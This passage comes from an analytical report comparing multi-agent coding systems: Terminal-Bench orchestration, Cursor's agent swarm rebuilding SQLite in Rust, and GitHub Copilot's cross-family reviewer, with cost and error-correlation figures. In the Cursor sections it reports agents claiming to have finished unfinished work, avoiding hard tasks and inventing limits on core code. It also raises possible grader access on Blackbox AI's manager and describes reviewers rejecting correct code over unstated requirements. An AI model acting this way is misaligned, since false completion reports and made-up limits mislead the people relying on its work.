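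The team's success rate varied widely between tasks. It solved 54 tasks in all five attempts, 28 in only some, and seven in none. On the 28 inconsistent tasks, it succeeded in 77 of 140 attempts, or 55%. If every task had the same 78% chance of success on each attempt, the team would solve almost all of them at least once in five attempts, because 1 − 0.22⁵ is 99.9%.

This makes it possible to sort the 98 failed attempts:

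| Kind of task | Failed attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one other attempt | 63 | 64% |
| Attempted but never solved | 20 | 20% |
| Refused every time | 15 | 15% |

Almost two-thirds of the failures came on tasks that the team was able to solve. It never solved four of the tasks it attempted: compiling the CompCert compiler, two tasks involving interpreters for MIPS processors, and a text-retrieval problem. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 page states that no task in that version remains unsolved, so other agents can solve these four.

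The 93% is an upper bound, like the five-attempt score in the Bjarnason study. It isn't evidence that the team is better than Opus 5 alone, which would also gain from repeated attempts. Opus 5 probably matches the team's single-attempt score for less money, with enough left over for another attempt.

### Blackbox AI and the missing comparison

A result from Blackbox AI, which sells multi-agent coding, looks much better for orchestration. Its *Orchestrator–Executor* describes Opus 4.8 directing the cheaper GLM-5.2 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.0. The pair scored 69.7%, compared with 58.4% for GLM-5.2 alone, so it solved ten more of the 89 tasks. The cost per task rose from $0.84 to $2.40.

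Blackbox AI doesn't report a score for Opus 4.8 alone, so its results don't show whether GLM-5.2 contributes anything. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports 70.0% for Opus 4.8 alone, at 88 cents a task. The harness again differs, and the price is uncertain because the same model cost $2.41 a task when Vals AI moved to version 2.1. But as far as one can tell, the pair did about as well as Opus 4.8 alone and saved no money, so a developer who could afford Opus 4.8 had little reason to add GLM-5.2.

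The choice of worker mattered. With Kimi K2.7 in place of GLM-5.2, the team scored 58.4%, the same as GLM-5.2 without a manager, and cost more than twice as much. The team solved eleven tasks with GLM-5.2 that it failed with Kimi, and only one with Kimi that it failed with GLM-5.2, a larger imbalance than chance would usually produce.

Blackbox AI attributes the gain to tasks with a hidden correct procedure, which a strong manager finds and writes into the brief. In one code-breaking task, Opus 4.8 specified an attack that needed about 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ steps, where brute force would take 2⁴⁰. GLM-5.2 alone ran out of time. That is a convincing example of a result that depended mostly on the plan. The database task, which was repaired in version 2.1, is less convincing because its instructions and tests didn't match. Success on tasks like that may depend on guessing what the tests check for.

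Blackbox AI's post also doesn't make clear whether the manager had access to the hidden tests when it reviewed work. The company describes the review as checking work "against the grader", but agents should not have access to those tests, and Terminal-Bench gives no credit on its leaderboard for trials that exploit loopholes. The manager probably wrote its own tests in the style of the official ones, since the company also mentions "a grader-shaped check".

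Another claim is that the manager can't be replaced, because the score roughly halved when GPT-5.5 took that role. Yet GPT-5.5 alone scored 73.2% in Vals AI's runs, higher than Opus 4.8, so it presumably understands the tasks well enough to plan. It's more likely that Blackbox AI had tuned its prompts to Opus, or that GPT-5.5 was specifically bad at delegating, which would fit Liu's view that managing is a separate skill.

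OpenAI has published the kind of comparison that Blackbox AI left out. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% alone and 91.9% in Ultra mode, where it works with subagents. Delegation can evidently accompany a higher score on this benchmark, even for a model already near the top. The figures don't include costs, so it is unclear whether the three-point gain came from dividing the work or from doing more of it.

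## Cursor's planners and workers rebuilding SQLite

Unlike Terminal-Bench tasks, which are small enough for one agent to finish, the job that Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, gave its agents was far too big for one context window. Cursor's Wilson Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that in July 2026 a swarm of agents wrote a version of SQLite, a small, widely used database, in Rust. The agents worked from the 835-page manual, without access to SQLite's source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet. Cursor then graded the result on a suite of queries it had never mentioned to them.

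Every model combination that Cursor graded in its new harness eventually passed the whole suite. The cheapest, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker, cost $1,339, while GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. The experiment is good evidence that better coordination can make a failing team of agents succeed, but weaker evidence that pairing a strong planner with cheap workers produced the saving, because Cursor changed both models between those two runs and did not grade an agent working alone on the same job.

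### From a shared file to a tree

Cursor arrived at its design by trial and error while building a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first agents as equals that claimed tasks in a shared file, which they locked while changing it. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor later tried a single lead agent that planned, delegated, reviewed and merged. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this agent stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and said it had finished when it had not. He thinks it had too many roles.

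The arrangement that lasted is a tree, in which a root planner splits up the goal and can give a large part to a subplanner, which can split it again. Workers at the ends of the branches each carry out one task. For SQLite, the root planner might create subplanners for reading queries, running them and storing data on disk, and the storage subplanner might ask a worker to write the code that reads one kind of disk page. In the browser version, each worker edited its own copy of the code, had no contact with other workers, and then sent the planner a report that included any concerns and departures from the task.

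A single agent building a database has to keep the overall design, its progress and the details of the current function in one context window. Planners in the tree never write code, so compiler errors and test output don't fill their context, while workers leave the planning to them and can use their own context for one narrow task. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than the parallel work. Cursor could test this by running the same tree with one worker at a time, which would keep every context small but remove the parallelism.

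In this design, hundreds of agents write code at once, which Cognition warned against. The browser swarm ran for about a week and produced over a million lines of code. Lin now calls the result a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software, and Fortune (2026) described the system as buggy, incomplete and expensive to run. Cursor rebuilt the harness and tried SQLite again, which the old swarm had struggled with.

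### Two harnesses on the same job

SQLite's developers created the hidden test suite, sqllogictest. According to DoltHub's *Testing Dolt's SQL Engine* (2019), they generated millions of queries from templates and ran them on established databases such as MySQL and Postgres to get the expected answers. A typical test fills a small table and selects the rows where one column is below 6, and the correct answer is rows 1, 2 and 3. The grade is the share of queries the new database answers correctly.

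Cursor ran four model combinations in both harnesses. Two used a single model as both planner and worker, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5. The other two used Composer 2.5 for the workers, with either Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 as the planner. Rust code is organized into packages called crates, and a commit is a saved set of changes.

| Measure | Models | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade at four hours | All four combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
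| Merge conflicts | Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in about two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Crates | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code | Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 (100% grade) | 9,908 (100% grade) |
| Lines of engine code | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 (97% grade) | 4,645 (100% grade) |

The new harness scored higher with all four combinations. But Cursor apparently ran each one only once, and if the two harnesses were equally good, the new one would still win all four comparisons one time in sixteen. The four-hour scores also depend on the order in which agents built things. Some agents laid broad foundations first and scored low for hours before a late jump, so Lin advises readers to look at trends rather than exact scores.

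The collapse of the old Grok run is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain. But all of the figures on conflicts and crates come from that run and its replacement, and that run was the old harness's worst. Cursor had to pause it before the two-hour mark. With Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 planning, the old harness eventually did almost as well on the suite as the new one, although it needed four to six times as much code.

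The old Grok run made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new run's pace. The new run therefore made roughly 970 commits in two hours, or eight a minute. Lin also says that the new system peaks at about 1,000 commits per second. At that rate it would have passed the run's two-hour total in one second, so the peak figure must describe a very short burst or a different job.

Fewer commits also explain much of the fall in conflicts. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits and had at most one conflict for every two commits. The conflict rate at least halved, but the drop in commits was larger. This fits Lin's view that most of the old run's activity was busywork.

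### How the agents got in each other's way

Two planners working independently can design the same thing twice. For example, the query and storage planners may both need a way to represent a column's value and create two incompatible versions. In the old Grok run, the 54 crates included three separate SQL packages. Cursor addressed this in the prompts, which now require planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to make sure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. The new run settled on nine crates early and never added another.

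Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Merge software can't resolve conflicting design decisions, so Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared documents. Code that relies on a decision references the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two documents contradict each other, an agent called a reconciler merges them, and the new decision reaches the affected code through the references.

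Cursor has changed its mind about who should resolve merge conflicts, which occur when two agents make incompatible changes to the same code. During the browser project, it removed an integrator agent because every change had to pass through it, and Lin wrote in January that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had found that workers handled them badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts, and unlike the integrator, it shouldn't delay changes that don't conflict.

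Some files grow too large because many agents each add a little code and none is responsible for keeping the file short. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents touched the file with the most conflicts. Workers can now flag an oversized file. The harness then blocks new commits to it, and an outside agent splits it up.

Agents also treated core code as off limits, even when it needed to change. This is a mild case of an invented constraint, since Cursor wanted them to change it. Lin thinks models learned the habit from working in existing codebases alongside people, which is plausible but, like Liu's theory about solo training, untested. Cursor's remedy was to let workers deliberately break other code. Suppose a worker realises that a storage function that returns every value as text must return numbers too. The worker may change the function, even though it is outside its assigned task, and leave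 a comment explaining why. Code that still expects text then fails to compile, and each agent that runs into the error reads the comment and updates its own part.

Cursor made all these changes together, along with a new version control system to handle the volume of commits, so it's impossible to tell how much each one helped. Two of the fixes rely on the compiler to find code that no longer matches a decision. They would probably work less well in a language like Python, where many mismatches appear only when the program runs.

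In the browser project, Cursor had also found that when it required every commit to be completely correct, a single typo could stall the whole system. Many agents would leave their tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release.

### Reviewers that see different things

Later work can build on uncorrected errors, so Cursor added several kinds of reviewer. One received the worker's full transcript, another only its output, and another only the codebase. Cursor also tried reviewers with different models or personalities. Lin calls these "lenses" and says none caught everything, but lenses with different blind spots worked well together.

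If each of three reviewers misses 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 6.4% of errors (0.4³). If they all miss the same errors, the second and third reviewers add nothing. Reviewers that share a model and a transcript are probably closer to the second case, which is one reason to use a reviewer from another model family.

False alarms also add up. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of correct work, at least one of three independent reviewers will wrongly object to about 27% of it. Someone then has to decide which objections to ignore. Lin gives no figures for errors caught or false alarms. He suspects that the stacked reviews contributed a lot to quality. He also says they cost far less than the work they checked, but his cost breakdown covers only planners and workers.

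Cursor also let the agents keep a Field Guide, a folder of notes for later agents. The harness puts the guide's index into every agent's context at the start, and the only rule is a limit on the number of lines. Since the models can't learn permanently during a run, Lin thinks the notes should record surprises, so that the same things don't surprise the next agent. He calls the early results promising but doesn't report a run without the guide.

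### Runaway spirals with GPT-5.6 Sol

Cursor had wanted to use OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5, but Lin says that in the swarm it went into "runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced". He says the model seems more sensitive to literal and emphasized wording than the others Cursor tested. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts for the newly released model, and adjusting them for one model alone would have made the comparison unfair.

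Lin's account of the browser project suggests one way a spiral could happen, though he doesn't describe what happened in one. When Cursor told planners to "generate many tasks", they produced only a few, so Lin recommended a range such as 20 to 100. He also found flat prohibitions, such as a ban on partial implementations, more effective than reminders. Such wording pushes a cautious model to do more, but a very literal model might apply it to even the smallest part of the job. If one planner created 20 subplanners and each of those did the same, the third round would add 8,000.

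That is a guess, and Cursor hasn't tested its own explanation either, though it could by removing the emphasis from the prompts and rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol. In January, Cursor had praised GPT-5.2 for following instructions precisely, so the later version of the swarm may have failed because of a trait that helped an earlier one.

The episode also qualifies Lin's statement that the new swarm did better in every model configuration, which is true of the four configurations that Cursor kept. A developer who puts a newer model into a working swarm can't assume it will do at least as well as the old one.

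### Cost by role

*Cursor Agent Swarms*, on dsebastien.net, calls Lin's post the most useful public document so far on the cost of agent swarms, because Cursor priced several model combinations on the same task. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the totals from Cursor's chart.

| Planner | Workers | Total | Cost of workers | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
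| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | $411 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Not given | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Over $1,300 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | Not given | Informally |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | $9,373 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | Not given | Informally |

Lin describes the Opus and Fable runs without Composer as solo runs, apparently meaning that one model filled every role, as with GPT-5.5, not that one agent worked alone. The worker cost for the Fable and Composer pair follows from his remark that its planner cost slightly less than Opus did.

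In the cheapest run, the Opus planner cost $928, or 69% of the bill, although the Composer workers used the vast majority of the tokens. In the GPT-5.5 run, the workers accounted for 89% of the bill. The workers also accounted for $8,962 of the $9,226 difference between the two runs. According to Lin, a large task needs a frontier model at only a few points, mainly to divide the work and settle the design, and a cheaper model can then follow detailed instructions.

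The Composer workers seem to have cost less than the GPT-5.5 workers mainly because they used fewer tokens, as with Copilot Fusion, although The Decoder attributes the difference almost entirely to pricing. By The Decoder's own count, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. If workers accounted for 90% of the tokens in both runs, a million worker tokens cost about 71 cents with GPT-5.5 and 18 cents with Composer. GPT-5.5 therefore cost about four times as much per token, and its workers used almost six times as many tokens.

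Lin doesn't explain the lower token use. Opus may have written clearer instructions than GPT-5.5, Composer may need fewer tokens as a worker, or GPT-5.5 may have had an unlucky run. Each explanation would lead to different advice for someone choosing models.

The run with Opus in both roles is a better comparison because the planner stays the same. Switching to Composer workers cut the cost of that run by 74%, but Cursor graded the all-Opus run only informally, and Lin draws no conclusion about its quality. Grok 4.5 in both roles cost less than a Fable planner with Composer workers, so using one moderately priced model throughout can be cheaper than using an expensive planner.

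Cursor didn't report a run with Composer as both planner and worker, which would have been the best test of Lin's claim that the planning needs a frontier model. According to The Decoder, Composer performs about as well as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on benchmarks, so it is a capable worker. If it can also plan a database, most of the $928 spent on Opus was unnecessary.

The two runs with Composer workers differ only in the planner. Fable costs about twice as much per token as Opus, but planning with it cost slightly less because it used fewer than half as many tokens. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, which made the whole run 67% more expensive. Fable's shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out, as Opus 4.5's plans may have done in the experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues. The workers under Fable also ended up with about twice as much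 engine code. But the Fable run passed about two-thirds of the suite in its first hour, so its plans can't have been very bad. With only one run of each, the difference might not recur.

Cursor has a financial interest in these results because it sells the harness and sets the price of Composer. SpaceX, which develops Grok, recently bought Cursor. The three cheapest runs all used a model from Cursor or SpaceX.

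### The code that Cursor published

A perfect grade on sqllogictest means the database returns correct answers to the suite's queries. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* says the program doesn't test speed, disk and memory use, transactions, or simultaneous access by several users. A database could therefore score 100% and still lose data in a power cut. SQLite's developers use sqllogictest alongside other suites. According to SQLite, one of these, TH3, has 50,362 test cases, and its longest run before a release performs about 248.5 million tests.

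The agents may also have had information that wasn't in the manual, because SQLite's source code and sqllogictest are both public and the models were probably trained on at least some of that material. After each run, Cursor reviewed the code for shortcuts and checked that the agents hadn't built only the features the suite tests.

Outsiders can't check that for the graded runs, because the codebase Cursor published, minisqlite, comes from the all-Opus run. Lin says it looks great at first glance but that Cursor hasn't analysed it more deeply. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), which appeared three days after Lin's post, is the most detailed outside review. It counts about 200,000 lines of Rust, 14 crates and 5,650 tests. The database has no command-line program, no C interface (which many programs use to connect to SQLite) and no prepared statements (the standard way to reuse a query with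 different values). It also doesn't lock files between separate programs, so two programs writing to the same database could damage it.

The review mainly lists missing features, and it mistakenly attributes the 70,000 merge conflicts to the browser project. Still, the missing features are enough to rule out replacing SQLite with minisqlite. They also make Lin's line counts harder to interpret. The engine from the Opus and Composer run supposedly has 4,645 lines, compared with 200,000 in the published codebase and about 155,800 lines of C in SQLite. Lin doesn't define engine code, and the published total probably includes tests, so the small figure is weak evidence of how complete that database is.

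*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* also argues that the task suits a swarm unusually well. The manual specifies the goal in detail, the Rust compiler catches many mistakes immediately, and a program can check the answers. Most product teams are still working out what to build, so a swarm would only help them build the wrong thing faster.

A few commercial projects do have a fixed goal. The Decoder reports that 64 instances of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Like Cursor's agents, they started with a detailed description of the result, in this case the existing program.

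## A reviewer from another model family in GitHub Copilot

In GitHub's setup, which is simpler than Cursor's stacked reviewers, one agent does all the work and a model from a different company criticizes it. GitHub launched this reviewer, called Rubber Duck, in April 2026 as an experimental part of Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. In GitHub's tests on SWE-Bench Pro, adding GPT-5.4 as the reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

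The result is promising, but GitHub left out the comparisons that would explain it. Experiments by other groups suggest that a second look can help a weaker writing model a lot, and that the reviewer's strength may matter as much as its model family. They also show that a reviewer can ruin good work.

### What the reviewer does

GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic that can read the codebase but can't change it. It is named after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a rubber duck, which often helps them find the mistake. The main agent gives the critic its plan, code or tests, and the critic returns a list of problems, each with a suggested fix, sorted into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. It is instructed not to comment on style, naming or formatting. The main agent then decides what to change.

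Copilot may request a critique after drafting a plan, after a complex change, and after writing tests but before running them. GitHub expects the plan critique to help most, because a flawed plan is easy to fix before any code depends on it. The test critique matters because a model can base its code and its tests on the same mistaken assumption. In the deleted-account bug, an agent that assumes a missing user should get an empty profile page will write a test that expects one, and the test will pass.

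The main agent can also call the reviewer when it is stuck, and the user can call it at any time. For small changes, Copilot usually skips the review. So the main agent often decides whether to call the reviewer, as in Quesma's team, and it may not do so when it is confident but wrong.

In May, GitHub added a Claude reviewer for sessions run by a GPT model and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. GitHub says Rubber Duck became generally available in Copilot CLI at Microsoft's Build 2026 conference. An experimental version reached VS Code on August 26, according to Hyrax's *Rubber Duck Confirms What Scan-Time Review Still Has to Do*.

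### A scheduler that would have run nothing

One of GitHub's examples comes from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The agent proposed a scheduler, a program that starts routine jobs at set times. According to Rubber Duck's review, the scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs, and even if the agent fixed this, one of the scheduled jobs was an infinite loop.

GitHub doesn't show the code or the revision, but this is a familiar mistake in asynchronous code, where a program starts a task and carries on without waiting for it. Starting the scheduler may only register the jobs. If the program then reaches its last line, it ends before the first job is due. The usual fix is to add a line that keeps the program running. With that fix alone, the scheduler would run until it reached the looping job, which never finishes and could block all the others. The agent would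 also need to either remove the loop, so that each scheduled call does one round of work, or run that job as a separate program.

In a second case, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, so every search query lost three of its four filter categories. In a third, new code for the forum software NodeBB stopped writing a value that three other files still read, which would have broken email confirmation. None of these bugs raises an error where the mistake was made, so an agent that waits for a crash could easily miss them. But GitHub doesn't report how often Rubber Duck catches such bugs, how often it objects wrongly, or whether these three patches later passed the hidden tests.

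### Three-quarters of an unknown gap

GitHub says Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Opus but gives none of the three scores behind that figure. It also reports that Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with Rubber Duck on problems that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Since GitHub says Rubber Duck helps more on difficult problems, the overall gain was probably below 3.8 points either way. If so, the gap between Sonnet and Opus was less than about 5 points (3.8 ÷ 0.747).

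Because the gap is so small, chance changes in the scores can greatly change the share that the reviewer closes. Suppose Sonnet scores 40%, Sonnet with a reviewer 43.7%, and Opus 45%, so the reviewer closes 74% of the gap. If the reviewed score rises by one point and the Opus score falls by one, the share becomes 118%. If both move the other way, it becomes 45%. Bjarnason and colleagues saw scores vary by more than one point between runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified.

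GitHub presumably ran all three configurations in its own harness. If so, the comparison avoids the distortion caused by using different harnesses, which *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts at up to 29.8 points for the same model on SWE-bench.

GitHub didn't report GPT-5.4's score on its own, which is the most important omission. If GPT-5.4 solves as many problems as Opus, a developer could use it for the whole job, and Sonnet's gain may come from following a stronger model's advice. A test with Opus 4.6 as Sonnet's reviewer would help show whether it matters that the reviewer comes from a different family, provided that Opus and GPT-5.4 are about equally strong. GitHub also didn't report a run in which Sonnet reviewed itself.

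GitHub also did not publish costs. The trade article *GitHub Copilot CLI Gets a Second Opinion* (2026) states that Sonnet with Rubber Duck costs less than Opus alone. This is plausible, but each critique adds waiting time and model usage, according to GitHub's documentation. In a later evaluation of its harness, GitHub writes that cross-family critique improves results "beyond what any single model produces alone", but again gives no figures. In the April test, Sonnet with Rubber Duck still scored below Opus alone.

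### Swapping writer and reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several of the missing controls with newer models. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writer and reviewer on 116 medium and hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench. The reviewer read the puzzle and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to output a final program. In the table, "fixed" counts failing drafts that became correct, and "broken" counts correct drafts that the review made incorrect.

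| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5 solved 15 more puzzles after reviewing its own drafts, so most of the benefit didn't require a second model family. Using Opus as the reviewer added another six, but that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, and Opus was also the stronger model. Some fixes had little to do with reasoning. In one, the reviewer removed stray formatting that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

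Opus alone beat every reviewed version of GPT-5.5's drafts and cost less. Opus scored almost the same reviewing as writing, which may be because a reviewer that must output a whole program can also solve the puzzle from scratch. Starting from scratch is less practical in a large codebase, and Liu's review-only loop gained far less on real bugs.

The harmful pairing resembles one that GitHub now offers, with a Claude model writing and GPT-5.5 reviewing. In one puzzle, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues suspect that their prompt encouraged such rewrites, since it included no separate step for the reviewer to decide whether to intervene. Rubber Duck only sends comments, so the main agent can reject a bad suggestion. That probably makes it safer, though nobody has published the same experiment with a reviewer that only comments.

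### When two models miss the same bug

The argument for a second family, like the one for Cursor's varied reviewers, depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. In most real pairs, the mistakes are neither independent nor identical. If two auditors each miss 30% of bugs and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share of bugs both miss is 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*. That is 9% if their misses are independent, 19.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 30% if they miss the same bugs.

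The same problem affects a writer and its auditor. An auditor that misses 30% of bugs in general may miss far more of a particular writer's bugs if it shares the misunderstanding that caused them.

When models write code, their failures overlap substantially. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems and recorded which tests each program failed. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share rose to 71.8%.

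In simulated majority votes among five programs, using a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five. Mixing models therefore helps, but gives less than half of the theoretical benefit. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests failed, which is a reason to doubt that telling a model to act as a reviewer removes its blind spots.

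*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found particularly clear evidence of shared mistakes. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, but used coding agents to write 48 versions. Out of a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

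Many of the faulty versions were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for example when the points lie almost in a line. Models from several companies made this mistake, in three programming languages. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding of the geometry would approve the code. But none of the versions written in Codex failed, so a well-chosen second model might have caught the mistake.

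Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of that reduction came from outvoting the worst version, which failed 10,469 times. When two of the three versions shared the circle mistake, the vote was wrong.

It's unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often, even across companies. After accounting for accuracy, the study found that models from the same company agreed only about 2 points more often, or 7 on a second leaderboard. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where the stronger models'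 failures were more distinct. Their evidence is closer to Rubber Duck's task, but most of the models they tested are small or old by now.

### Approving familiar answers

A model reviewing its own work might favour it, besides repeating the same mistakes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model's own answers may be better, so counting how often it prefers them can't establish favouritism. For code, tests can provide an independent measure of correctness. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) scores each verdict and test result as 1 or 0, subtracts the test result from the verdict, and averages the differences. If five of ten programs pass their tests and the judge approves eight, its bias is +0.3. A higher bias for its own programs than for other models' programs would suggest favouritism.

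The best support for GitHub's design comes from outside programming. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. They measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers a verifier accepted were kept. Verifiers helped most with answers from other model families and least with their own answers. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled what they would have written.

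Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues think this is because the models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's. Such checking would also explain why Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar pattern on seven reasoning benchmarks, where choosing answers by agreement among several models worked better than having one model judge its own.

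The evidence of favouritism is weaker in coding. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 separately graded the same 414 pieces of work from six coding models. Opus showed no bias towards Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the solve rates based on the two judges' grades were within 3% of each other. Both judges followed a detailed rubric, which may leave less room for preference than an open request for criticism. Avoiding shared blind spots is therefore a better reason to choose a reviewer from another family than avoiding favouritism.

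### Correct code, rejected

A reviewer from any family can also reject code that works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if short Python functions did what their descriptions said. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26% and 62% of the correct functions, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct functions when it only had to answer yes or no, and 88% when it also had to explain and fix any problem.

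With the longer prompts, the model did catch nearly all the buggy functions. But the prompts seem to have made it more likely to reject any code, without making it better at telling good code from bad. In 14% of the false rejections, the main reason given was that the code broke a requirement nobody had stated.

As the writer improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the reviewer's objections. On the easiest of these settings, Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of correct functions and 98% of buggy ones. At those rates, if 80 of 100 patches are correct, a reviewer rejects about 21 good patches and 20 bad ones. If 90 are correct, it rejects about 23 good patches and 10 bad ones, so 70% of its objections are wrong. This is probably part of why GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts but made Opus's worse, since Opus's drafts contained fewer mistakes.

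These were small functions, many with planted bugs, and real bugs are much harder to find. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests (proposed code changes) that each introduced a known bug. The best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with a chance to revise their own reviews, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A developer who judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound could badly overestimate how many bugs it finds.

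If each auditor misses two-thirds of the bugs, even two fully independent auditors together miss 44%. Pereira and colleagues conclude that these systems should assist human reviewers and shouldn't decide which changes are merged. Their earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) warned that reviewers designed to find every issue produce many spurious findings, so GitHub's instruction to report only serious problems seems sensible.

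Adding reviewers may matter less than how the developer instructs them. *Adversarial Review* (2026) compared model reviews of 100 real pull requests with the comments human reviewers had made. It used the F1 score, which rewards finding the humans' points and penalizes comments that match none of them. Two reviewers together scored 0.503, barely above the 0.495 for a single reviewer. A system in which the agents challenged each other scored 0.457 with one set of prompts and 0.533 with another.

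### Switching models at every step

An older experiment suggests that two models can help each other without handing over a plan or adding a separate review step. In August 2025, SWE-bench's developers changed one line of mini-SWE-agent so that it randomly chose GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 for each step. Both models worked from the same history, so each had to continue from the other's searches, edits and mistakes.

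When the two models strictly alternated on SWE-bench Verified, they solved 333 of the 500 tasks (66.6%), more than either did alone. This cost about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the costs of using each model alone. A score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so a small lead could be due to chance. The developers also tried random switching with several model combinations on 50 tasks.

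| Models mixed | Solved by the mix | Solved by each alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32, 33 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 32, 33, 29 |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32, 29 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 31 | 32, 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 20 | 32, 16 |

Only the first combination beat its best member. SWE-bench's developers think this is because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were so evenly matched. But GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same company, were just as evenly matched on these tasks and gained nothing from being combined. This weakly suggests that using different model families mattered, although with 50 tasks the difference between 39 and 31 is less than two standard errors.

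Taking turns may work as continuous review. A model that takes over a failing approach may be less likely to choose the same next step, so it can break a loop that the other model would have stayed in. If so, some of Rubber Duck's gain may come from simply using a second model rather than from having it review. GitHub could test this by having Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 take turns on SWE-Bench Pro at the same cost per task as Sonnet with Rubber Duck.

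## Anthropic's separate evaluator and thousand-agent team

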